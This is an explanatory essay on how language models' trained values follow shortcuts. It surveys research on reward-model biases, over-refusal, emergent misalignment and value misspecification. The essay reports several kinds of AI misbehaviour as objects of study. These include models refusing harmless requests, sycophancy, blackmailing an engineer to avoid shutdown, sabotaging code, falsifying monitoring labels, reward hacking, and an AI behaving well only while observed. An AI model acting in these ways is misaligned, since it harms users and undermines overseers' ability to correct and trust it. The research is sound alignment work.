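Many of the driving experiments separated a cue from the thing it usually accompanied, for example by painting a shadow under a fridge. Researchers can test a language model's values in much the same way. They separate the quality people approved of in training from a cue that accompanied it, and see which of the two the model follows. If people wanted accurate answers, and accurate answers also tended to be long, researchers can test whether the model prefers a short accurate answer or a long inaccurate one.

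Clean experiments are harder to design for values than for driving perception. People can agree on whether a fridge is on the road, but they disagree about whether an answer is too long or a request is harmful. The more convincing experiments therefore use questions with a definite right answer, or have people judge the same altered answers that the model judges.

### How preference training works

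A language model first learns to continue text from a very large collection of documents. To shape its values, developers have it write two answers to the same prompt and ask people, or another AI model, to choose the better one. They use many such choices to train a reward model, which gives every answer a score. The gap between two scores should predict which answer people would choose. If answer A scores *a* and answer B scores *b*, the usual formula for the probability that people choose A is

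*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(*b* − *a*)).

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%. The developers then train the language model to write answers that score highly, usually with a penalty for straying too far from its earlier behaviour.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what this last step does in the ideal case. If the model used to give answer *y* with probability π₀(*y*), and the answer's score is *r*(*y*), its new probability is proportional to

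π₀(*y*) × exp(*β* × *r*(*y*)),

where *β* is the strength of the training. Suppose a model agrees with a user's mistaken belief 20% of the time, and answers that agree score one point higher than answers that correct the mistake. With *β* = 1, the model will agree 40% of the time, and with *β* = 2, 65% of the time. The effect nearly disappears if the model almost never agreed to begin with.

A cue can therefore gain influence twice, once when the reward model learns from people's choices and again when the language model learns from the reward model. Most of the experiments test reward models, which are easy to study because they give every answer a numerical score.

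### Length, jargon and a confident tone

*Patterning in Practice* (2026) cites earlier work which found that the longer answer won 56% to 63% of the time in open preference datasets. Reward models trained on such data turned this mild imbalance into a strong correlation between length and score. That correlation alone doesn't show that the models learned a shortcut, since longer answers may be more complete.

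In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite answers to be longer, more list-like, heavier in jargon, more flattering or vaguer, trying to change one property at a time. The model then rewrote each result without the added property, so that both versions in a pair were rewrites. For each property, people judged 100 pairs, with three people per pair. Four reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs on average, compared with the 50% expected by chance. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed on more than half.

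A strong preference isn't enough to show that a model has learned a shortcut. Reward models chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time, but people liked lists about as much, and the models' choices differed from people's on only about 15% of those pairs.

The training data is a likely source of some of these preferences. In a sample of 2,500 examples, when only one of two answers used jargon, people chose that answer 54.4% of the time. But jargon appealed to people less in the altered pairs, where it was the main difference between the answers. We would expect this if jargon accompanied good answers without making them good. Across all five properties, the correlation between having more of the property and being preferred was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a strong reward model.

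Bharadwaj and colleagues then retrained the reward models with extra examples in which the altered answer was rejected. The models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon. It rose slightly for lists and flattery, because the models now penalised these more than people did.

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found a similar overcorrection for length. For each of a set of school maths problems, they prepared a correct answer, a wrong answer of about the same length and a padded correct answer nearly three times as long. An older reward model chose the correct answer no more often than chance when the two answers were of similar length, but usually chose it when it was padded. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the data to remove the preference for length, were more likely to score the wrong answer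 above the correct one when the correct one was padded.

Tone also affected the five reward models. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of correct answers, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. All five tended to favour a blunt wrong answer over a hedged wrong one.

These cues were fairly easy to remove. Fein and colleagues averaged a reward model's internal activity over answers with a cue and over answers without it. The difference between the averages gives a direction *p*, and they subtracted the part of the activity *h* that lay along it:

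*h* − (*p* · *h*)*p*.

Doing this for hedging made the reward models penalize uncertain answers less and left their average accuracy on a general benchmark at 70.1%. Doing it for length lowered that accuracy to 69.3%. The models' ability to judge quality evidently didn't depend much on either cue, so it is more reasonable to call the cues spurious.

### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, was harder to remove. Fein and colleagues chose questions for which a reward model gave the right answer the highest score. They then added a right or wrong suggestion from the user and checked how often the model favoured the suggested answer.

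| Reward model | Agreed with a wrong user | Agreed with a right user |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 63% | 60% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | over 99% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |

A model that followed only correctness would agree with wrong users 0% of the time and with right users 100%, while one that followed only the user's opinion would always agree. AllenAI-Llama-8B comes closest to following the user. DeBERTa's results look more like confusion than deference, since it agreed with right users slightly less often than with wrong ones.

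Subtracting a direction for agreement couldn't reduce agreement with users who were wrong without also reducing agreement with users who were right or causing other problems. This may be because users are often right, so agreement is partly a legitimate sign of a good answer, much as the background is a legitimate clue to a half-hidden road sign.

Shapira and colleagues tested whether a reward model's preference for agreement carries over to a language model's behaviour. For prompts containing a false belief, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the belief and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the correcting answers a higher average score on most prompts, but gave the endorsing answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40%.

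They then had a language model write several answers to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. Choosing from more answers made agreement more common on prompts where the reward model scored agreement higher, and rarer on the others. This is good evidence that the scores drove the change, because the same procedure had opposite effects depending on which answers scored higher. A model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it.

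*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) describes such failures as misgeneralization from spurious correlations in the preference data, which is essentially how vision researchers explain shortcuts. Shapira and colleagues put more of the blame on the people whose choices make up that data. If people prefer answers that agree with them, a reward model that favours agreement has learned their preferences correctly. The learned category still differs from the one the developers intended, but better learning from the same choices wouldn't fix that.

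### Requests that only sound harmful

Developers also train language models to refuse harmful requests. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) built a program that searches for prompts on which this and other trained behaviours misfire. The program combines properties such as "contains financial terms" and has a language model write prompts with those properties. It then scores the target model's responses and favours the properties that led to the worst responses.

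In the search, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to help with routine shopping code, apparently because it involved terms like "invoice" and "voucher", and GPT-5.1 refused a legitimate educational request about the Holocaust. Both models wrongly refused all 75 of the prompts that the search finally selected for them, while Claude Opus 4.5 wrongly refused only 1% of its 75. These figures show how easily a search could find failures, not how often ordinary users encountered them.

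When Murray and colleagues reworded prompts from several of their searches 20 times each, the models still failed at nearly the same rate. But the rewordings kept the substance of each request, so they don't show which feature caused the refusal. Replacing "invoice" with a neutral word would test that more directly. Tülu 3's developers published its training data, so the researchers were able to trace some of the model's failures to patterns in that data and test the explanation by removing examples.

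They also found that a model can contradict itself about a sum it can do. When someone asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 5 + 8 = 13, it replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 13. Something about the question triggered the contradiction.

Unwarranted refusals might have a similar explanation. A model might refuse a harmless request because it mistakes the request for a harmful one, or it might classify the request correctly and refuse anyway. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao et al., 2025) examined this difference inside chat models, where a few fixed markers after the user's request tell the model to start answering. At the last word of the request, the model's internal activity clustered by whether the request was harmful, and by the last marker it clustered by whether the model was going to refuse.

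The researchers calculated one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal. Adding either one to the model's activity during a harmless request could make the model refuse. To distinguish the two directions' effects, they appended the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?" and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

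The change to "Certainly" is good evidence that the harmfulness direction is more than a tendency to refuse. The unchanged "No" is weaker evidence that the refusal direction doesn't change the model's judgment, because a push toward refusal would also produce a word like "No". A reader raised a related objection under a summary of the work, and Zhao and colleagues replied that the refusal direction may directly produce words of refusal.

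They also found that the two signals could disagree. Models sometimes refused requests that their internal activity marked as harmless. Some jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals, suppressed the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal stayed high. A detector that read the harmfulness signal in the model Qwen2 correctly classified 75% of one type of jailbreak, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model built to detect harmful prompts.

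In these cases, the models had roughly the right category but didn't act on it, like the driving model whose map was accurate but whose planned path cut the corner. The category may still differ from the human one. The harmfulness direction varied between types of risk, so the models may have had several narrower concepts instead of a single concept of harm.

### The same dilemma in different words

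A simple way to test whether wording affects moral judgments is to ask about both an action and its opposite. Someone who thinks a nurse should report a colleague's mistake will answer yes to "Should the nurse report it?" and no to "Should the nurse keep quiet?" In 2025, Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder gave language models and people moral dilemmas worded in both ways. Unlike the people, most of the models leaned toward "no" however the question was worded, so rewording a question could reverse their advice.

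Under any moral view, whether to report the mistake shouldn't depend on how someone phrased the question. The yes-no bias is therefore one of the clearest cases of an answer following a cue instead of a value.

Cheung and colleagues also found that the models had a stronger omission bias than people: they more often recommended doing nothing when acting would do more good but break a moral rule. This bias is harder to interpret, because people share it and some moral theories hold that causing harm is worse than allowing it. The models may have learned something like that principle, or they may have learned that cautious advice rarely gets a bad rating. After comparing models with and without the training that turns them into chatbots, the researchers concluded that this training was the likely source of both biases.

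Good moral answers can also be misleading, because a model might be imitating answers it has seen. In a 2026 article in *Nature*, Julia Haas and colleagues at Google DeepMind distinguished moral performance, which is giving appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is giving them because of the considerations that make them appropriate. They proposed combining tests that try to expose imitation with tests that try to confirm competence. One way is to change details of a dilemma that shouldn't affect the answer and, separately, details that should. Oh and Lee's driving experiment used the same logic, since hiding the cause of an accident should have changed a model's decision and hiding some background should not have.

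### Insecure code and villainous characters

The cues so far were mostly superficial. In emergent misalignment, by contrast, training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in many other ways. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding requests, each answered with insecure code that the user hadn't asked for and wasn't warned about. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026). Experts surveyed before publication had not expected this, according to *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, which reproduced the effect in much smaller models.

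The training examples were consistent with several rules, such as "put security flaws in code", "harm the user" and "act like a villain". The apparent intention seems to have mattered, because the original study found no broad misalignment when users in the training examples asked for insecure code for educational purposes. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes earlier findings that misaligned models of this kind can still refuse direct requests for harmful help, so they hadn't simply stopped refusing.

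Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, got the same effect by training GPT-4o on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. Training it on good advice about the same subjects didn't cause the effect. When asked for ways to make money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Using a sparse autoencoder, the researchers found an internal feature that had become more active after the training, which they interpreted as a "toxic persona". Strengthening this feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better.

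Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated this kind of analysis on four open models. Training on subtly harmful advice about medicine, law or security made 17% to 35% of the models' answers to test questions misaligned, compared with at most 0.4% after training on good advice. In one model, strengthening a single feature raised the rate to 62%. The researchers also tried strengthening 50 randomly chosen features in three of the models, and this almost never had the same effect.

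The web documents that most strongly activated these features included stories about villains and domination. Training models on those documents didn't reliably make them misaligned. A language model also wrote question-and-answer pairs from the same content, and training on those pairs did reliably cause misalignment. So the form or phrasing of the examples mattered as well as their villainous theme.

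These results suggest that the models had already learned something like the category "malicious character", and that narrow training made them behave like such a character. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for this, since a model's internal activity before the narrow training helped predict how misaligned its answers would be afterwards. People would recognise this category, and would probably include insecure code, dangerous medical advice and bank robbery in it. The models generalized along a human concept, though it was much broader than the behaviour in the training examples.

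Superficial cues can still determine when the misalignment appears. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish and contained a poisonous ingredient. The model learned a general kind of bad behaviour and associated it with the sea. It gave no misaligned answers to ordinary test questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip.

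Mixing insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations had a similar result. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers were misaligned in the standard test. When the researchers asked for answers formatted as Python code, the rate was 25.0%, and it was still 22.3% when only 20% of the examples were insecure code.

The standard test can miss misalignment that remains after a repair. Wang and colleagues found that about 200 harmless examples were enough to undo the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. But Dubiński and colleagues found that after as many as 10,000 helpful examples, models that did well on the standard test could still give misaligned answers when the prompt contained a cue related to code.

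### Teaching principles instead of cases

Developers would also like to use broad generalization to spread good behaviour. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to do this after it found that its Claude 4 models sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas. In one dilemma, an AI agent facing shutdown discovers that the engineer responsible is having an affair, which it can use for blackmail.

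Kutasov and colleagues concluded that such behaviour came mainly from a gap in Claude 4's training, though they also considered whether some part of the training had rewarded it. Nearly all of the model's training in good behaviour had consisted of chats in which it had no tools, while in the dilemmas it acted as an agent with access to things like email. They think that in unfamiliar settings the model fell back on what it had learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about dangerous AIs. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

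In most of their experiments, they further trained Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Haiku 4.5 or the base models underneath them. They then measured how often the models took the unethical option in three tests involving blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. The table shows the average rate for Sonnet 4 after training on different data, with the amount of data given in tokens (words or pieces of words).

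| Added training data | Amount | Took the unethical option |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with the AI behaving well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with more reasoning about values | About 30 million tokens | 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users facing their own dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

Training on examples of good behaviour in very similar situations helped surprisingly little. To improve the examples, the researchers had Claude write them with extra instructions, such as to be open about its uncertainty and to respect established rules, then removed the instructions before training. The new answers explained the ethics of the choice more often, and the models trained on them did much better.

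The advice examples were less like the tests. In them, a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and Claude gave thoughtful advice based on its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. These examples worked as well as a dataset 28 times larger that resembled the tests.

The difference between the two kinds of data was clearer in an automated audit that covers a wider range of misbehaviour. Training on cases like the tests didn't improve the audit results, whereas the model trained on advice had the best overall score. The commercial models followed a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on dilemmas resembling the tests, had a blackmail rate close to zero. But in situations very different from those dilemmas, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which hadn't been trained on them.

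This probably happened because training on the test cases left open which rule the model would learn. A model could do well on them by learning to decline whenever a story presents an obvious temptation, without learning anything about honesty or oversight that would apply elsewhere. That rule wouldn't help it advise a user on a copyright dispute, for example, where it had to weigh the considerations and explain them.

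It's less certain that the explanations themselves made the difference, though they clearly mattered in the three tests. Without the step in which Claude rewrote its advice to fit the constitution better, the rate of unethical choices rose from about 1% to 19%, so ethical subject matter alone wasn't enough. But the larger set of test-like dilemmas apparently contained a lot of reasoning about values too, and it didn't improve the audit results. The advice data may have carried over better because its situations were more varied or less like the tests.

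Kutasov and colleagues trained base models on documents instead of conversations, using texts about the constitution and fictional stories in which AIs behave admirably. A large, well-made set of these documents reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In experiments with a Haiku-sized model, the benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning. Models that could recall more of the constitution tended to do better in the blackmail test, which is some evidence that they hadn't merely memorised it. However, the models still gave different answers about what "Claude" believes and what "you" believe, so they hadn't fully adopted the character in the documents.

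Adding descriptions of tools to the chats used in reinforcement learning also helped a little, even though the tools were useless for the tasks. A plausible reason is that the absence of tools had become a cue for careful behaviour, and the added descriptions weakened that cue.

Anthropic ran these experiments on its own models, and Kutasov and colleagues say they don't fully understand why the methods work. They don't claim that the methods would stop a model from learning to reward hack (to get a high score by gaming the grading). *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) gives a reason for doubt. Its researchers used documents to teach a model that reward hacking is compatible with being well aligned, hoping that learning to hack wouldn't make it misaligned in other ways. The model expressed the belief even under hostile questioning, but the documents didn't prevent the wider misalignment. Stating the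 same idea in the prompts during training largely prevented it.

The wider problem remains unsolved. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* described cases in which frontier models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud and falsified labels meant for monitoring AI. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that the company's auditing methods can't yet rule out situations where Claude would choose to take catastrophic action on its own.

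### Which results fit the shortcut pattern

The table sorts the main results by whether they support the idea that trained values follow shortcuts.

| Result | Fits the shortcut pattern? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reward models' response to padding, jargon and hedging | Yes | Scores followed the cue more than correctness or human judgment |
| Agreement with mistaken users | Mostly | The models had known the right answer, but people may also reward agreement |
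| Yes-no bias | Yes | The advice changed with the wording |
| Training on test-like dilemmas | Yes | Good results didn't carry over to the audit |
| Refusals of harmless requests | Probably | The cue is inferred, and some models recognised the request as harmless |
| Preference for lists, omission bias | Fits both readings | People share them, and they may reflect real values |
| Separate signals for harmfulness and refusal | Partly against | The category was roughly right, but behaviour could follow something else |
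| Broad misalignment after narrow training | Against | It spread along a category that people recognise |
| Misalignment triggered by fish or code format | Fits both readings | The behaviour was general, but its trigger was superficial |
| Ethical advice and documents about principles | Against | Good behaviour carried over to very different situations |

The results against the pattern show that language models can generalize along human moral categories, but they don't show that models do so reliably. The fish recipes are a reason for caution, because the model's good answers to ordinary questions looked like evidence of good values, but its response when someone mentioned a fishing trip undermined that evidence.

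## Does the lesson carry over from cars to language models?

One way to get from the driving evidence to a prediction about language models is an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. Outside their training data, driving models' categories depart from human ones.
2. The cause is general and affects anything that learns from examples.
3. Language models learn their values from examples.
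4. So language models' values will also depart from human ones outside their training data.

People made a version of this argument about image classifiers more than a decade before chatbots became popular.

### From tanks to smiling faces

Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Magical Categories* (2008), used the story of the army's tank detector to criticise researcher Bill Hibbard's 2001 proposal to give machines an innate love of people. Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language. Designers would then build the result into more intelligent machines as their values. Yudkowsky objected that a powerful machine of this kind might fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces. Hibbard answered that a superintelligent machine would recognise expressions better than people do, so smiley faces wouldn't fool it.

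In Yudkowsky's version of the tank story, researchers trained a network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone. The network classified 100 more photographs correctly but did no better than guessing in the Pentagon's own tests. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones. Yudkowsky warned that the story might not be true.

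The tank photographs fit both "tank" and "cloudy day", just as photographs of happy people fit both "smile" and "anything shaped like a smile". Which category is correct depends on what the designers want, and the photographs don't record that. Someone sorting artworks, for example, would probably count the Mona Lisa's painted smile as a smile. Yudkowsky thought the right category seemed obvious to Hibbard only because Hibbard knew what the machine was for.

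Yudkowsky also argued that learning the intended category exactly wouldn't be enough. A machine that valued real human smiles would behave well while it was weak, because pleasing people would be its only way to get them. Once it was powerful, it could wire people's faces into permanent smiles. The tank story doesn't bear on this second argument, in which the machine recognises smiles perfectly but smiles are the wrong thing to value.

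In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard complains that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning, a framework that separates a machine's motives from its means of achieving them, with one kind of network. The difficulty remains because, in Hibbard's original proposal, a learned recogniser of happiness supplied the motive, so any mistake in that recogniser would become a mistake in the machine's motives. Hibbard revised the proposal in 2004 so that expressions of human agreement would correct the machine's idea of happiness. This resembles how developers now train reward models on people's choices.

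*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* traces the tank story to a probable origin in the early 1960s. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled attending a talk about a network that detected tanks, and suggesting from the audience that it had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. Nothing indicates that anyone confirmed this. (In Fredkin's account the tanks were in the sunny picture, the reverse of Yudkowsky's version.)

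The talk may have been about a project at Philco-Ford, whose researchers removed overall brightness from their photographs. The army classified the project's final reports, so the researchers couldn't easily have corrected a rumour about it. Branwen inferred the connection between the talk and the project, and it is a plausible guess at best.

In 1992 Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, two critics of AI, published the story and drew a more philosophical lesson from it. They wrote that when a network makes an unexpected association, one could equally say that it had been using a different definition all along, which is close to the disjunction problem.

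The argument doesn't depend on the legend, because similar things have happened. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich worked on a classifier for 54 classes of insect. Student workers had photographed the insects in alcohol, one class at a time, and the bubbles in the alcohol differed from day to day. A saliency map showed that the classifier relied on the bubbles rather than the insects. Still, a few true anecdotes don't establish how often this happens.

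### Are the premises true?

The claim about driving models is true of some laboratory networks, such as the depth network that failed to detect a fridge without a painted shadow. It is less certain for commercial cars, since none of the 11 cases from public roads established that a car had learned the wrong category. Misleading cues also don't always do much harm. In the traffic-sign experiment, unfamiliar backgrounds lowered the networks' accuracy by at most about a tenth of a percentage point. The premise should therefore read "sometimes depart", and the conclusion can't be stronger than that.

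Yudkowsky's argument for a general cause relies on counting. There are 16 possible images of four black or white pixels, and 2¹⁶, or 65,536, ways to sort them into "yes" and "no". If a teacher labels ten of the images, six remain, and 2⁶ = 64 sortings are consistent with every label. For any unlabelled image, half of the 64 give "yes" and half give "no", so the labels alone provide no guidance about new images. With larger images, the same number of labels leaves even more consistent sortings.

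Counting alone can't show that a learner will miss the human category, because the same argument would apply to a network that recognises new photographs of cats correctly, as many do. People also learn from examples, and their categories are similar enough for them to talk to each other. Yudkowsky acknowledges that the learner's *inductive bias*, its tendency to prefer some rules to others, is what matters. The lesson that does carry over is that examples don't determine a category by themselves. Whether a learner settles on the human category also depends on its design, its earlier training and the range of tasks it has to perform.

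Missy Cummings, an engineer and former safety adviser to NHTSA, argues for a stronger connection in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* (2023). She says that self-driving cars and language models work on the same principles, since both use statistics to guess what comes next, whether a word or a steering input, and neither understands the situation. A car can behave differently on the same stretch of road when the sun's angle changes, and a language model can reply differently when someone reorders the words of a prompt.

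Those examples show that both kinds of system can be sensitive to things that shouldn't matter, but not that the sensitivity has the same cause. Cummings also discusses phantom braking, in which a car brakes hard for no obvious reason. By May 2022, NHTSA had received 758 complaints about it in two Tesla models. Phantom braking is poor evidence for a shared cause because Cummings describes its own cause as still a mystery. Some of the other crashes in the article show that human mistakes in writing software have replaced human mistakes at the wheel, but a coding error in a car is not evidence about what a language model learns from examples.

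In Scientific American's *We Need Smarter Driverless Vehicle Regulations*, the transport engineer Steven Shladover writes of "fundamental differences" between driving and manipulating words. Those differences mostly concern the consequences of failure. Human drivers in the United States have an injury crash about once in every 61,000 hours of driving, or seven years of driving day and night, and a fatal one about once in 3.6 million hours. Software that replaces them has to be at least that dependable, a standard that software for writing text on a phone does not have to meet. Shladover's view is compatible with Cummings's, since two systems can learn in the same way and need very different standards of reliability.

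Language models learn their values from examples in the broad sense that developers train them on human writing, on people's choices between answers and on examples of good behaviour. But some of that writing explains principles and the reasons for them. A depth network gets no explanation of why a fridge is an obstacle even without a shadow. Networks that learned only from labelled pictures or recorded driving therefore provide weaker evidence about a system that also learned from explanations.

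The premises also don't fully support the conclusion. The driving premise is about categories, meaning what a model counts as a car or an obstacle. "Values" can mean a model's categories of good and bad, but it can also mean whatever determines the model's actions. A model could be excellent at telling honest statements from dishonest ones and still lie. Even if every premise were true, the argument would establish only that the model's idea of honesty differs from ours somewhere, not whether that idea determines its actions.

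### Models that know what people value

Matthew Barnett argues in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) that language models have largely closed the first half of that gap. He is addressing Yudkowsky, Soares and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. In one of his older essays, Yudkowsky imagines someone whose mother is trapped in a burning building and who wishes for her to be farther from its centre. A device that granted the wish literally could throw her out of the building. The wisher also wanted her alive, unhurt and much else, and writing all of that down would be very hard.

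Barnett argued that GPT-4 usually does what people mean instead of what they literally ask, and gives reasonable answers to ethical questions. He said designers of a later system could ask such a model whether an outcome was good or bad, and use the answers as an approximate statement of human values. He took this as evidence that specifying human values for a machine is easier than MIRI had suggested. He did not claim that GPT-4 cares about those values, or that MIRI had expected advanced AI to be unable to understand them.

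Yudkowsky replied that predicting what people approve of is different from preferring it, and that MIRI's argument had always been about preference. He compared progress on prediction to making smoother ball bearings for a perpetual-motion machine. The machine would need bearings, but they were never the main obstacle. He said the complexity of human values still mattered because designers had to get something large and intricate into a system's preferences.

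Participants also disagreed about how useful a model's judgments would be. One summarised Barnett as claiming that a very short instruction, "call GPT and ask it what's good", can now point to human values. A critic answered that an instruction to dial a random phone number and ask whoever picks up is also very short, and that nobody thinks it solves the problem. Others found the comparison unfair because a stranger on the phone is slow and lacks context, while a model's grasp of human values could be part of the system making the decision.

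Soares doubted that good answers to ethical questions were enough even to specify what an AI should pursue. Knowing to call an ambulance for someone in labour is different from identifying what a very powerful system could safely pursue to the limit. The disagreement was also partly about what "human values" means. The term can refer to what people say when asked, which GPT-4 could already report fairly well, or to what they would conclude after long, careful reflection, which nobody yet knows.

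One commenter also fairly challenged Yudkowsky's distinction between predicting and preferring, asking what evidence there is that a model that reliably follows people's intentions only predicts their preferences and has none of its own. A year later, Barnett restated the argument in terms of behaviour. Around 2015, many people expected a general AI to pursue a slightly flawed goal rigidly and literally, but current language models usually don't.

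Barnett's argument is strong for situations that people have often discussed, but it is weaker evidence that a model's knowledge controls its actions, because some models refused requests that they internally represented as harmless.

### Two ways to miss happiness

*Misgeneralization as a misnomer*, a post by Soares, divides the problem differently. It describes two hypothetical AIs that tell jokes, buy flowers and listen to people's troubles during training. Once they are more capable, one of them locks everybody in separate, heavily defended cells and pumps them full of opiates. That AI was pursuing happiness all along, but its concept of happiness matched the human one only in ordinary cases.

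The other AI had a mixture of desires, such as for energy and memory, that happened to produce kind behaviour in training, but it never pursued happiness. When conditions changed, the balance of these desires changed too, and the AI spent most of its resources on things that had little to do with happiness.

Only the AI with the opiates fits the definition of concept misgeneralization. Soares thinks the remedies also differ. Designers would have to correct that AI's concept in extreme cases, but they would have to get the other AI to pursue one concept in the first place. A smarter AI might understand what people mean by happiness, and Soares accepts that GPT-4 could already explain why opiates in a cell don't count. But that understanding could be in one part of the system while something else determined its goals. Soares gives the example of humans, who now understand that evolution selected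 their ancestors for having descendants, though many use contraception anyway.

The contraception example shows that a creature can understand the process that shaped it without adopting that process's "goal". It is weak evidence about how often this will happen in AI, because humans did not evolve by being trained on descriptions of reproductive success or tested on their understanding of it.

Readers of the post questioned whether the two AIs are different in kind. One argued that both have ended up with the wrong goal, and that having one clean substitute differs only in degree from having a thousand small ones. Whether something counts as a single goal also depends on the concepts used to describe it. "Energy or memory" sounds like two goals, but someone could invent one word for both, just as "stop signs or pictures of stop signs" can be described as one category.

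Another reader objected that the AI with the opiates might not have misgeneralized. If training rewarded it for making people happy, and drugged people would have scored as happy, then it would still be doing well by the standard it was trained on, and the fault would lie with the people who chose that standard. On this view, whether the failure counts as misgeneralization depends on how the reward would have scored a situation that never came up in training.

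Steven Byrnes, an AI-safety researcher, replied that the "mis" in "misgeneralization" is only the programmer's judgment. Another participant suggested "malgeneralization" instead, to avoid implying that there is one naturally correct way to generalise, but conceded that it could sound like an accusation of malice.

The objection about degree may be right, but the distinction still matters for testing. Asking a model whether drugged prisoners are happy could expose a bad concept of happiness, but not a system that can give the right answer and acts on something else. The self-driving car that stopped for a cyclist only because of its separate safety rules is a simple example, since a test of whether it could detect a cyclist would have found nothing wrong.

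Soares also mentions an AI that wants something else entirely and behaves well because it expects people to shut it down if it doesn't. Nothing in the driving evidence resembles this. A depth network that misses a fridge will miss it whether or not anyone is watching, so researchers can find the error by repeating the test. If a language model could behave differently when observed, the methods that worked for cars would be less reliable.

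### What human language adds

A driving network has to learn from pictures what counts as an obstacle, but a language model can learn from what people have written about borderline cases. Yudkowsky's example of a borderline case was Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage whose family fought in court over whether to remove her life support. Pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece couldn't help a machine decide whether removing it would be murder. Nobody then was on life support, so the labels people would have given those pictures wouldn't reflect the considerations that matter in her case.

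That is a good objection to learning values from labelled pictures, but a weaker one to learning them from text. A language model trained on modern writing has learned the arguments people made on both sides of the Schiavo case, and it can apply them to cases nobody has labelled. The objection still applies when a new technology raises considerations that people haven't yet written about.

Language training has probably taught models to tell smiles from smiley faces. A reader of *Magical Categories* recently asked a language model about smiley faces, and it answered correctly. Another reader pointed out that a system that optimized only for high ratings would have given the same answer, because people would rate it highly. The answer is evidence that the model has the right category, but not evidence of what the model would do if it could make either smiles or smiley faces.

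Better understanding might not make good values more likely than bad ones. In the discussion of Barnett's post, one participant argued that a richer model of the world makes every goal easier to specify, including the wrong ones. Suppose training favours goals with short descriptions, so that each extra bit halves a goal's chances. If the intended goal takes 50 bits and a substitute that does equally well in training takes 40, the substitute is about 1,000 times more likely (2¹⁰). If better understanding shortens both descriptions by 30 bits, the ratio stays the same.

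The numbers are invented, and the two descriptions might not shrink by the same amount. A model trained on human writing might represent "honest" more compactly than "whatever raters mistake for honest", because people use the first concept constantly and rarely need the second. This would be more plausible if different learners broadly agreed about everyday concepts. Overall, training on language makes a model more likely to have human categories, but it remains uncertain whether the model acts on them.

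### Crashes and disputed answers

A car's mistakes can have consequences that nobody disputes. If a detector misses a lorry and the car hits it, the engineers know that something went wrong, however they think the detector works. They can also compare the car with human drivers, using figures like one injury crash in 61,000 hours. Nobody has a comparable figure for dishonest advice, partly because people disagree about which advice is dishonest.

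Gwern Branwen argues in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* that biased data often becomes less of a problem when a system is in continuous use, because each mistake gives engineers a new example they can use to correct it. A wrong goal doesn't get corrected this way, and it becomes more harmful as the system gets better at pursuing it. Branwen therefore considers wrong goals the more serious worry and thinks the tank story distracts from them.

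One of the essay's examples shows how human judgment can fail to correct a model's mistakes. Researchers trained a simulated robot arm using people's judgments of its behaviour. The arm learned to move between the camera and its target, where it only appeared to have reached the right position. Measuring the distance between the arm and the target would have revealed the error. A language model's flattery can similarly go uncorrected, because a user who enjoys a flattering answer may reward it, and no instrument measures how far the answer is from the truth.

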